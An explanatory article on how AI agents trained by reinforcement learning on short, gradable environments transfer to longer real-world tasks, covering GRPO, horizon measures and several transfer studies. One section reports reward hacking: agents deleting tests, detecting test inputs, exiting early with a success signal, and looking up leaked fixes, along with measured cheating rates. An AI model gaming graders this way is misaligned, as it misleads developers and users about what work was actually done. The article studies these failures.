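# Transfer of AI agents' skills from short training environments to long real-world tasks

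## Environments, horizons and the assumption of transfer

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or business software. Its harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, some memory and a loop in which to act. One common way to train agents is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training process makes the behavior behind good scores more likely. This training happens in environments, which are bounded settings with a task, tools and a grader. The grader is the program, rubric or person that scores the agent's result. A typical environment holds a copy of a buggy software project, a terminal, and tests that pass only once the bug is fixed.

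Developers build training environments because they expect practice there to improve the agent's work elsewhere, and testers use similar environments because they expect scores there to predict how well the agent will do that work. *Transfer* is a change, caused by training, in performance on tasks outside the training set. The *transfer assumption* is the broader claim that ability measured on bounded tasks predicts performance on real work that is longer and different.

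A test score might predict real-world performance even if training on test-like tasks doesn't transfer, because generally capable models do well at both. Training can also raise the score much more than it improves real work, which makes the score a worse predictor than it was. METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, raised this problem in a January 2026 note. Any task that a program can grade can also serve as a training environment, so a test that doesn't overestimate real-world performance has to be more realistic than the AI companies' own training tasks, and such a test is hard to build.

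### One turn of the training loop

In the software bug example, the model makes several complete attempts, or *rollouts*, at the same task, say eight. The rollouts differ because the model picks its words and actions partly at random. After each one, the grader runs the tests and gives a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail. An optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make what it did in the better rollouts more likely and what it did in the worse ones less likely. Then the loop moves on to another task.

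"Better" here means better than the other attempts at the same task. A widely used rule for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of an older method, PPO. It saves memory because it needs no second network to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of rollout $i$ is

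$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose two of the eight rollouts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2 \cdot 6}/8 \approx 0.433$, so each pass gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each fail gets about $-0.58$. If seven had passed, each pass would get only $+0.38$ and the one fail would get $-2.65$. The rarer outcome gets the advantage of larger magnitude, whether it is a pass or a fail. The exact figures depend on the implementation. *OR Else* (2026) points out that a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and that the convention for the standard deviation matters. Using $G-1$ instead of $G$ changes the advantages in the first example to $+1.62$ and $-0.54$. The full training objective also limits how far a single update can move the model.

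On long tasks, it matters that this rule applies the same advantage to every token (a word or word fragment, which the model reads and writes one at a time) in a rollout. If an agent takes 299 sensible actions and ruins the job with the 300th, the update discourages all 300. Training can separate the good actions from the bad one only by comparing many rollouts.

The other feature is that the model learns nothing from a group whose members all get the same score. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with pass-or-fail rewards the update equals the group's standard deviation times the contrast between passing and failing rollouts. The standard deviation is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when it is unanimous. If the model solves a task with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts is unanimous with probability $p^G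 + (1-p)^G$. For a group of eight, that is 66% when the model succeeds one time in twenty and 92% when it succeeds one time in a hundred. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups wasted this way at 44%. Training on a task far beyond the model's present ability therefore uses a lot of computation and gives almost no signal.

Training also takes many attempts. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used the advantage formula above to train a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with 16 outputs per question, 32 questions per step and 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million outputs. Simple rules scored the outputs, for instance by matching a final answer or running test cases. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Each output was a written answer to a single question. If each were instead an hour-long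 agent rollout, 5.3 million of them would take roughly 600 years of running time, which developers could spread over many machines but would still have to pay for. This is the main reason training favors short tasks that a program can grade, and why agents' performance on long real-world tasks then depends so much on transfer.

### Four meanings of "horizon"

People measure a task's length in at least four ways, and often use the word "horizon" for all of them. The figures below are invented to show how far these measures can diverge.

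| Measure | Fixing a hard bug | Starting an overnight data export and checking it in the morning |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | 6 hours | 10 minutes |
| Agent's actions | 80 | 4 |
| Tokens | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Clock time for the agent | 35 minutes | 12 hours |

The bug fix is the longer task by three of the measures and much the shorter one by the clock.

An agent's *time horizon*, proposed by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's *step horizon* is the number of actions it needs from the agent. Tokens matter separately because models can use only a limited number of them. DeepSeek-AI capped outputs at 32,768 tokens for most of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run and then doubled the cap. Accuracy and output length both jumped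 at that point, though the questions had not become longer.

The most harmful confusion is between human working time and clock time. In headlines about agents, a "week-long" task usually means one that would take a person a week of labor, around 40 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes agents as typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. At five times human speed, an agent would finish the week's work in eight hours. Completing such a task is therefore not evidence that the agent can look after software for a week while customers write in and other people change the code. Nor does the fact that an agent ran for a week show how difficult its task was.

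Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

### Where the idea came from

The word "horizon" entered AI forecasting with a different meaning from all of these. Kwa and colleagues trace their measure partly to a 2020 framework that they credit to Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, then colleagues at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) estimated the computing power sufficient to match the human brain, but left aside what it would take to train such a system. The concept of *effective horizon length* comes from Cotra's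 *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which addressed training.

Effective horizon length is the amount of data a model must process, on average, to tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes the definition in full. The unit is the subjective second, roughly a second of experience at human pace. Delayed consequences lengthen the horizon, but so do noisy or rare feedback and rare situations that matter a great deal. Cotra's estimate of training cost was

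$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

where $F$ is the computation per subjective second, $H$ the effective horizon length, $P$ the number of parameters, and $K P^{\alpha}$ the number of horizons' worth of data that a model of that size needs. Cost rises in proportion to $H$. A year has about 32 million seconds, so going from a one-second horizon to a one-year horizon multiplies the bill by 32 million. Cotra thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible, and the median cost accordingly ranged from about $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ arithmetic operations.

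The same report gives an early version of the transfer assumption as a reason why the true figure might be low: some short-horizon behaviors might generalize to longer horizons. For example, a large model trained on arithmetic with ever longer numbers might learn the actual rules and then handle numbers of any length. Cotra also gives an example from practice, OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota, which won games of about 20 minutes after training with a horizon of about two minutes. This is less encouraging than it looks, because the bot won largely through superb short-range combat that made up for mediocre strategy.

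Today's usage descends more from Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), which proposed rating AI systems against human experts working under a time limit. A "t-AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) beats most experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts, but not the AI, are limited to time *t*. A one-second AGI would have to do tasks such as recognizing objects in images. A one-hour AGI would have to handle problem sets and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI would have to supervise large projects or write a new operating system. Ngo expected long tasks to be harder for AI because longer episodes go further beyond anything seen in training, and because training on them takes more computation and more real time, which leaves less data.

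The main disagreement already appeared in replies to Ngo's post. One commenter expected developers to "get away with mostly training on shorter tasks" plus a little fine-tuning on longer ones, and so estimated that training would take about $10^{29}$ operations, rather than the roughly $10^{36}$ that the commenter attributed to Cotra and others. Another objected to sorting tasks by duration at all, because summarizing a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but only the research requires building a web of new concepts. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but still expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise guess.

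### Five claims in one

The transfer assumption combines several claims: that ability carries over to other environments, to longer tasks, to untidier tasks, to real workplaces, and to output that somebody can use. Each could hold or fail independently of the others. Suppose an agent has learned to fix bugs in a test software repository and passes 90% of its tasks. Each bug would take an engineer about an hour, comes with a clear report, and has a test that determines whether the fix works. A company then gives the agent its invoicing product to maintain for three months. If this goes badly, the company needs to know which claim failed. More varied training environments, for example, would not help if the agent's patches are fine but sit unread for weeks.

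A new environment can lower an agent's success rate even if the bugs are as short and clear as before. The invoicing product uses another programming language, and the agent has a different harness. If training taught the agent to reproduce a fault and narrow down its cause, much of that should still work. But the agent may have learned that the fault is usually in the most recently edited file, which was true in the test repository only because of how its makers planted the bugs. In that case, its success rate drops on the first day. The invoicing tasks are then *out-of-distribution*, meaning that they differ from the training tasks in kind and not only in detail. The same agent might still manage a very long job in the old repository.

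An agent that can fix every individual bug may still fail when a company's product has to move to a new database. The move would take an engineer three weeks and the agent several hundred actions, far more than any training task required. Success on tasks with more steps than any in training is called *horizon generalization*. It fails here if the agent makes a wrong assumption at action 40 that goes unnoticed until action 400. The company can partly avoid such failures by dividing the move into hour-long pieces, each with its own test, but someone has to divide it. Cotra argued in 2020 that work that already comes in short, repetitive chunks, such as customer service calls, might need no long-horizon training at all.

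Length and messiness are separate problems. If a customer reports that invoice totals "sometimes look off," an engineer who knows the product might need only 20 minutes to resolve it. But there is no failing test, the cause may be a rounding error or a tax rule the customer misread, and a careless fix could send out wrong invoices that can't be recalled. METR scores features like these, which tidy test tasks lack, as *messiness*. An agent that completes a long database move correctly because the specification was exact could still fail at this shorter task.

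A simulated task can include vague requests and irreversible mistakes. A workplace adds difficulties from outside the task, such as access rights that take two days to arrive, a colleague editing the same file, or a meeting decision that nobody wrote down. Staff also choose which tasks to delegate. The *field success rate*, the share of real tasks given to an agent at work that it completes without human intervention, can therefore be lower than the test score because the surroundings are harder, or higher because staff delegate only the easy tasks.

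Finally, suppose the agent closes 200 tickets in the three months with no help. The company has gained something if engineers merge its patches after a quick look and complaints fall. But if they spend as long checking each patch as they would have spent writing it, the company has gained very little, even though every earlier measurement looks good. Fewer interventions also don't necessarily mean proportionally less work. METR warned in a January 2026 note that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human labor.

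## What carries over from one environment to other tasks

Suppose an agent trains on spreadsheet tasks and passes one task in two of its eight rollouts. In both, it reopened the finished file to check the totals and saved the file in the top folder, which happens to be the only place the grader looks. The update reinforces the whole rollout, so both actions become more likely. Over thousands of rollouts, the reinforcement of actions unrelated to success averages out, because they occur just as often in failures. But saving to the top folder helps on every task in this environment, so the agent keeps doing it, and the reward alone can't distinguish it from careful checking.

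Checking results, recovering from errors and reading a tool's output before acting on it should help in almost any task. Tool formats, task templates and grader quirks are specific to one environment, and relying on them elsewhere is useless or harmful.

Developers usually check for memorization with a held-out set, meaning tasks from the same environment that they keep out of training. This exposes an agent that has merely memorized answers. The agent with the folder habit gets through, because the held-out tasks come with the same tools and the same grader. If $s$ is the part of the gain that comes from general habits and $q$ the part that comes from local regularities, the held-out set shows only their sum:

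$$\Delta_{\text{in}} = s + q$$

A 12-point gain could be all $s$ or nearly all $q$. Distinguishing the two requires a test with different tools, different tasks and a different grader, where $q$ should add nothing to the score.

### Training on office work, testing on software

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) make this argument and then run such a test in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data and environments to AI developers and built the training environment they used.

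The environment has 363 training tasks in 27 categories of professional work, such as preparing spreadsheets and slides, scheduling, searching the web and managing files. None involves software engineering. The agent uses its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. A successful rollout typically takes 30 to 40 turns of tool calls. A Python program then grades the files the agent leaves behind, criterion by criterion.

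The starting model, the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, fully passed only 16.8% of these tasks at least once in four attempts, so a pass-or-fail reward would have given most groups of rollouts no signal. Mehta and colleagues therefore trained it in two stages. First, the model imitated 3,000 high-scoring rollouts that another open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, had produced on the same 363 tasks. They then used reinforcement learning on those tasks, with a relative of GRPO and partial credit for the share of criteria met. Rollouts that met fewer than half the criteria also had a minimum reward for effort, which could reach 0.40 even if they met none: 0.05 for each of the first six tool calls, 0.05 for finishing normally and 0.05 for using more than three different tools.

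| Test | Kind of work | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | Same environment | 10.0% | 27.5% | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many applications | 22.2% | 31.8% | +9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Resolving issues in software repositories | 20.5% | 26.3% | +5.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service conversations | 54.8% | 60.1% | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% | +3.5 |
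| Terminal-Bench 2 | Difficult command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% | +2.8 |

The SWE-Bench Pro result is the most interesting because the training set contained no software tasks. The 5.8-point gain means the model solved about 42 more of the 731 tasks. The held-out gain looks much bigger but is based on fewer tasks. The model went from solving 4 of 40 to solving 11.

Mehta and colleagues compared rollouts on the same tasks before and after training. Another AI model traced where the attempts diverged, and the researchers checked its reports against the raw records. They describe four differences: the trained model set more accurate local goals, understood its data better, kept track of the original requirement while fixing side problems, and checked what mattered before stopping. On one Toolathlon task, the original model computed a conversion rate as clicks divided by store views and got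 figures above 100%. The trained model worked out the order of events and divided store views by clicks. On a SWE-Bench Pro task, a test required behavior that the agent had been told to change. The original model restored the old behavior to pass the test, while the trained model recognized that the test was out of date.

These examples come mostly from tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed, so they make the training look more effective than it is. The counts over all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks are better evidence. The share of runs in which the agent ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. Repeated material fell from 22.5% to 14.3% of what the agent retrieved, and the average patch shrank from 416 added lines to 112. The reward made no reference to software tests, so something broader than the environment's own routines seems to have carried over.

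It's much less clear that the environment was responsible. The teacher, Kimi K2.6, can write software, and a model that imitates 3,000 of its rollouts might pick up its general way of working even from office tasks. Much of the software gain would then come from the teacher. Mehta and colleagues didn't train a model with only one of the two stages, which would help to settle this. They also didn't train without the effort reward, which directly encouraged the agent to keep calling tools and to finish. In an earlier evaluation, success on Toolathlon's office category rose from 0.0% to 16.5%, and part of that rise may just be because the agent was more likely to attempt the tasks.

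Toolathlon is also not a fully external test, because the training environment reused some of its tool definitions, and Toolathlon scores influenced the choice of both the starting model and the teacher. The team did only one full training run, so the variation in gains between runs is unknown. The 2.8-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2 could easily be noise. Further passes through the same 363 tasks eventually made the model worse, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as overfitting.

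### Corecraft and the transfer ratio

An earlier Surge AI experiment avoids the problem of the teacher by using reinforcement learning alone. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, in Corecraft, one of Surge AI's own environments. Corecraft simulates customer support at a fictional seller of PC parts, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records, such as orders, products and warranties. Experts wrote the criteria for each task, and a language model judged the agent's final response against them. The reward was the share of criteria met, but the agent had to meet all of them to pass a task.

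After one pass through 1,000 training tasks, the pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. Scores also rose on four external tests. Dividing each external gain by the held-out gain gives a rough *transfer ratio*:

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{out}}}{\Delta_{\text{in}}}$$

| Test | Before | After | Gain (points) | Transfer ratio | Share of failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
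| Corecraft, held-out | 25.37% | 36.76% | +11.39 | – | 15% |
| BFCL Parallel | 91.0% | 95.5% | +4.5 | 0.40 | 50% |
| BFCL Simple | 91.5% | 93.5% | +2.0 | 0.18 | 24% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | +7.4 | 0.65 | 24% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | +6.8 | 0.60 | 8% |

A point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another, so a ratio of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60% of what the agent learned carries over. The agent scored 91% on BFCL Parallel before training, so even a perfect score afterward would have given a ratio of only 0.79. Ranking the external tests by the share of earlier failures that training eliminated would move BFCL Parallel to the top and Toolathlon to the bottom. The ratio's denominator is also somewhat arbitrary. Corecraft counts a task as failed if the agent misses a single criterion, and a looser rule would change all four ratios without any change in the agent. The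 ratio is most useful for comparing training environments when the starting model and the external test are the same, but the two Surge AI experiments used different starting models.

Toolathlon is the most informative of the external tests here because it includes tasks very different from selling PC parts, such as managing server deployments and grading coursework. Mehta and colleagues ran it three times, and the number of its 108 tasks that the agent solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19, so the agent became more consistent as well as more often successful.

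Training outside Surge AI's environments has produced similar gains. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes a stage of reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks in which the agent uses tools to read and change a database. This stage added 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas and 9.8 on the retail part of τ²-Bench. Both gains are measured from the model's scores just before the stage, so earlier imitation training can't explain them.

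Mehta and colleagues attribute Corecraft's results to the quality, diversity and realism of the environment. They didn't train on a less realistic version for comparison, and Surge AI has a commercial reason to promote these qualities. Other researchers have tested how much realism matters and got a rather different result.

### When practice in one place hurts in another

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained small models (3 billion and 7 billion parameters) in one of five simple environments at a time and tested them in all five. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), questions to answer with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and a grid world in which the agent moves between objects (BabyAI).

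On average, the 7B model gained 41 points in its training environment but only 3.4 in the others, a transfer ratio of about 0.08. The 3B model gained 51 points in its training environment and 3.3 in the others. Across the 40 combinations of a model, a training environment and a different test environment, scores rose in 28 and fell in 12.

Some of the improvements have a clear explanation. After training on SearchQA, the 7B model's score on WebShop rose from 28.59 to 47.07, and both environments require the agent to write good search queries. In one case that Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained agent pasted the entire shopping request into the search box, while the trained agent searched for the key details.

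Training on BabyAI produced the worst failures on other tasks, and testing only on held-out BabyAI tasks would have missed them. The training raised the 7B model's BabyAI score by 21.79 points but cut its WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. The 3B model gained 24.72 points on BabyAI, but its ALFWorld score fell from 13.19 to 4.50.

Xi and colleagues blame the failure on BabyAI's interface, which lists the valid actions at every turn. In their view, the agent comes to depend on the list and struggles where there isn't one. If so, it learned a regularity specific to BabyAI, but their own results fit this explanation poorly. None of the other four environments provides such a list, yet the 7B model improved on two of them, ALFWorld and TextCraft. The 3B model gained 13 points on WebShop, where the 7B model collapsed. The study also doesn't test the explanation directly by training on BabyAI with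 the list removed. The failure is solid evidence that transfer can be negative, but its cause is uncertain.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a Meta study by Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), found more damage. They trained an 8B model on WebShop, ALFWorld, a simulated science laboratory (SciWorld) or Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, and ran each experiment three times. Success in environments outside the training set fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons. For example, training on ALFWorld raised success there by 47.2 percentage points but cut success on WebShop from 34.4% to 15.2%. Part of this decline is probably forgetting. The model had almost no success on WebShop until Liu and colleagues gave it 20 steps of training there to create a usable starting point, and the later training may have overwritten that new skill.

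Training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle preserved performance on other tasks better than training on ALFWorld's realistic chores, so realism didn't predict which environments did least harm. Two other features fit the results better, namely how much information the agent has to read at each step and how much planning the task demands. Four environments are too few to establish that, so Liu and colleagues tested the first feature directly by adding irrelevant text to what the agent saw in half the rollouts, such as a monitor in an ALFWorld room displaying a random shopping page. After ALFWorld training, success on WebShop was 23.8% with this noise and 15.2% without it. The noise may help by disrupting superficial patterns, so that relying on them no longer works. But the model scored 34.4% on WebShop before the training, so in this case the noise limited the damage and produced no positive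 transfer.

This weakens Surge AI's explanation more than its results. Corecraft is realistic, but it is also full of incomplete records, conflicting timestamps and long workflows, so an agent trained there has to read and plan a lot. Liu and colleagues would look for those same features.

### Similarity, variety and scale

Agents transfer better between environments that work alike. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes training a 4B model in one of six social environments and testing it in the rest. The two largest gains were between two price-negotiation settings. Training on the first raised the score on the second from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on the second raised the score on the first from 0.318 to 0.502. Agents transfer even more easily to harder tasks in the same environment. When Xi and colleagues trained their 7B model only on easy WebShop tasks,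 its score on the hard ones rose by 60 points. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) similarly describes agents that cope with harder versions of a game but not with games that work differently.

The positive results may depend more on this kind of similarity than is apparent from the tests' names. Surge AI's agents and the *Rufus-Air* agent trained on structured tool calls, and most of their external tests use them too. Learning to fill in arguments correctly, or to read an error message from a tool server, would help on all of those tests. WebShop and ALFWorld each have their own commands, so they have less in common. The result on SWE-Bench Pro is harder to explain this way.

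Variety in training probably matters as well. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes a much larger model, reports that reinforcement learning on code and search alone did not improve results on three tool-use tests. Training on synthetic general tasks, such as planning a trip under a long list of constraints, substantially improved results on all three. DeepSeek generated these tasks automatically, and its full collection contained 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports gains on new combinations of familiar environments, a milder form of novelty.

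The evidence on code is contradictory, though. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), large-scale training on coding tasks improved performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. That project had more than 100,000 code tasks, and its wider training suite also covered terminal work, web development and general tool use. Its result could differ from DeepSeek's because of the amount or mixture of training, the starting model or the choice of tests.

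What agents are rewarded for can affect transfer even when the training environment stays the same. *State2State* (2026) trained agents in a simulated science laboratory and then tested them on ALFWorld's household chores. Reinforcement learning on the laboratory's human-written tasks transferred little. Training agents to reach particular states of the laboratory transferred better, perhaps because it relies more on knowing how actions change the environment and less on the template of any one task.

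Model size may also explain the difference, since the clear failures come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and the Surge AI and DeepSeek successes from models with over 100 billion. Larger models may start with more general habits that training can strengthen. But the studies also differ in tasks, tools and training methods, and Xi and colleagues found that average transfer barely changed from 3B to 7B. Developers therefore can't assume that an environment that worked for one model will work for another.

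### When the score rises and the skill doesn't

An agent can also earn reward without doing the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, or grader exploitation when the flaw is in the grading. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes known methods in software environments, including deleting the tests, writing code that recognizes the test inputs, and making the program exit early with a signal that means success. The optimizer uses only the reward, so it reinforces such a rollout exactly as it would a real fix. In the earlier equation, the whole gain is $q$.

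Even sensible reward designs can raise an agent's reward without improving its work. In their office-task experiment, Mehta and colleagues first tried rewarding partial stretches of a rollout. The agent got better at earning credit for those stretches but not at completing the work, so they went back to one reward for the whole rollout.

Developers often build software environments by copying a public repository and resetting it to a date before a bug was fixed. An agent can look up the published fix if the copy still contains the later history or if the agent has internet access. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) calls this solution leakage and describes it as a recurring failure in training on repository repairs. The model's developers removed leaks from the environments, ran a separate "hack agent" to search for the remaining ones, and audited rollouts throughout training.

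Leakage also makes external benchmarks a weaker safeguard. Many software benchmarks consist of repositories prepared in the same way as those in the training environment, so an agent that has learned to search a project's history for the answer might score higher on them too, and the exploit would look like transfer. Guarding against this requires changing how the benchmark is graded as well as which tasks it contains. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) scores the same submissions with a leaky grader, which supplies the training reward, and a strict grader, which the agent never trains against. In a hypothetical example, training raises the leaky pass rate from 40% to 60% and the strict one from 40% to 42%, so only 2 of the 20 percentage points gained under the leaky grader reflect better solutions.

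How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, showed rates from under 1% of runs to more than 60%. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, counts cheating on ordinary tasks, including shortcuts that have nothing to do with a grader, so benchmark scores can't be corrected by subtracting its rates. But with differences this large, two agents with the same score may have done very different amounts of real work.

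Detection of cheating is also imperfect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a language model check agents' reasoning and actions for violations of its evaluation rules. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

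## Training on short tasks and being tested on longer ones

An agent that brings good habits to a new environment may still face tasks there that are much longer than any it trained on. Developers could train it on full-length tasks, but training works less well as tasks get longer, because successful rollouts become rare and a single reward at the end gives little information about which actions mattered.

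### Why long tasks give so little training signal

Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. It then completes an $n$-step task with probability $0.95^n$.

| Steps | Success rate | Groups of eight rollouts with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 25 | 28% | 7% |
| 50 | 8% | 53% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% |

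The agent is equally good at every step of every task in this table. Yet about half of its groups on the 50-step task contain no success, and GRPO produces no update from those groups. At 100 steps, nearly all the computation is wasted.

Even when a group of rollouts includes a success, GRPO still has a problem with *credit assignment*, working out which actions earned the reward, because it treats every action in a rollout alike. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic ESOpt* why this gets worse with length. The update adds up one term per action and multiplies the sum by the final reward. If no single action has much influence on the outcome, the variance of the update grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. With the same spread of rewards, a 50-step task would need about five times as many rollouts as a 10-step task to keep the variance the same.

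Real agents can notice and undo mistakes, so the table understates their success rates. By the table's arithmetic, raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 99% lifts success on the 50-step task from 8% to about 61%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* emphasizes this effect. This compounding is a good reason to hope for horizon generalization, because practice on short tasks might improve the individual steps, and that improvement would help most on long tasks.

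Zheng and colleagues also trained and tested a 4-billion-parameter model on Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. The agent filled in at most one cell per turn and got a reward only for a finished puzzle. After training with eight-rollout GRPO, the model solved 85% of the shortest puzzles, 68% of the middle ones and 41% of the longest. With PPO, it solved 91% of the shortest puzzles but 0% of the longest, because PPO's second network never learned to make useful estimates from such rare rewards.

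The paper's own method makes random changes to all the model's parameters, has each altered copy play whole games, and moves the parameters toward the copies that did better, so it doesn't have to assign credit to individual actions. It solved 53% of the longest puzzles but did slightly worse than GRPO on the medium-length ones. There were only 32 test puzzles at each length, so its 12-point advantage on the longest ones amounts to four puzzles. Scores fall by much more than that as the puzzles get longer, but length may not be the only cause, since a Sudoku with more empty cells also offers fewer clues for each move.

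### Changing only the length

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, tried to remove that confound by building tasks in which the decision rules and the reasoning stay the same and only the number of actions changes. Greater length alone made training severely unstable, which they attribute to the same two problems of rare successes and credit assignment. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a third-party summary of the study, describes steady improvement on short versions and sudden collapse on long ones.

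Kim and colleagues address the problem by reducing the number of decisions that have to go right before a reward arrives. One way is to use a *macro action*, a single decision that carries out several steps, such as filling three Sudoku cells in one turn. Another is to set a *subgoal*, an intermediate target with its own reward, such as completing one 3×3 block.

In the earlier example, bundling the 50 steps into ten macro actions brings success back up to 60% if the agent gets each bundle right 95% of the time. But if it makes as many mistakes inside a bundle as before, each five-step bundle succeeds only 77% of the time and the whole task still succeeds 8% of the time. Credit is then divided among fewer decisions, but the agent does not start out any more successful. Subgoals address the shortage of rewards more directly. If the task were split into five ten-step stretches, each graded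 separately and started from a correct position, the agent would complete each stretch 60% of the time, so almost every group of eight attempts at a stretch would contain both successes and failures. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* describes a related method, which divides rollouts at milestones and gives credit for partial progress between them.

According to the lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, both remedies made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained this way also did better on versions longer than those in training. For example, WisPaper reports that a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve puzzles with 45. It also reports that the agents struggled when a puzzle needed a technique that was missing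 from training. So the agents could apply techniques they already knew more times than they had in training.

These remedies suit Sudoku unusually well. The result of filling a cell is always predictable, so the agent loses nothing by planning three cells at once, whereas an engineer hunting a bug needs to see the result of one test before choosing the next. A finished Sudoku block is also easy to check, but for a database move, someone has to decide what counts as completing a third of it correctly.

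### Chains, workflows and sequences of tasks

Developers can also build long tasks from short ones. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked grade-school math problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. For example, the money someone earns from babysitting in the first problem sets the price of a wallet in the second. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write out one long solution, and rewarded it only for the final answer. The training followed a *curriculum* that began with single problems and moved up one length at a time to chains of five.

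| Problems in the chain | Before training | After the curriculum (lengths 1 to 5) | After training on length 5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.79% | 85.97% | 82.71% |
| 2 | 35.06% | 58.51% | 43.36% |
| 5 | 3.57% | 9.82% | 1.49% |
| 6 | 0.00% | 3.53% | 0.25% |
| 7 | 0.79% | 3.17% | 0.25% |
| 8 | 0.00% | 2.22% | 0.00% |

With the same amount of computation, training only on chains of five left the model worse at them than before. This is roughly what we would expect, because at a success rate of 3.57%, three-quarters of all groups of eight rollouts would contain no success. The curriculum works because each stage makes the next one feasible. For instance, training up to length three raised success at length four from 6.70% to 15.55% before the model had practiced that length.

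The results also count against the simple compounding story. A model that solves 82.79% of single problems should solve 68.54% of pairs if its errors are independent, but it solved 35.06%. Motwani and colleagues therefore add a second factor. In their model, the chance $s_j$ of still being right after problem $j$ is

$$s_j = p \, \sigma_j \, s_{j-1}$$

where $p$ is accuracy on a single problem and $\sigma_j$ is the reliability of whatever else a chain of that depth requires, such as keeping track of intermediate values. From the figures in the table, $\sigma_2$ rose from about 0.51 to 0.79 during the curriculum, while $p$ rose only from 0.83 to 0.86. Most of the gain on pairs therefore came from skills that single problems hardly exercise. Training on single problems alone barely helped with longer chains. (Some of the original shortfall may have a duller cause, because chaining can put awkward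 numbers into the later problems.)

Motwani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of their model, the number of rollouts needed to train directly at full length grows exponentially with length, and that a curriculum avoids this. But the proof assumes that the curriculum includes every length up to the target, and that training at shorter lengths does not improve $\sigma$ at longer ones. The gains on chains of six to eight problems are real but small, and they don't refute the second assumption, because a model that more often reaches the sixth problem with the right intermediate answer will finish more chains of six even if it is no better at anything specific to that depth.

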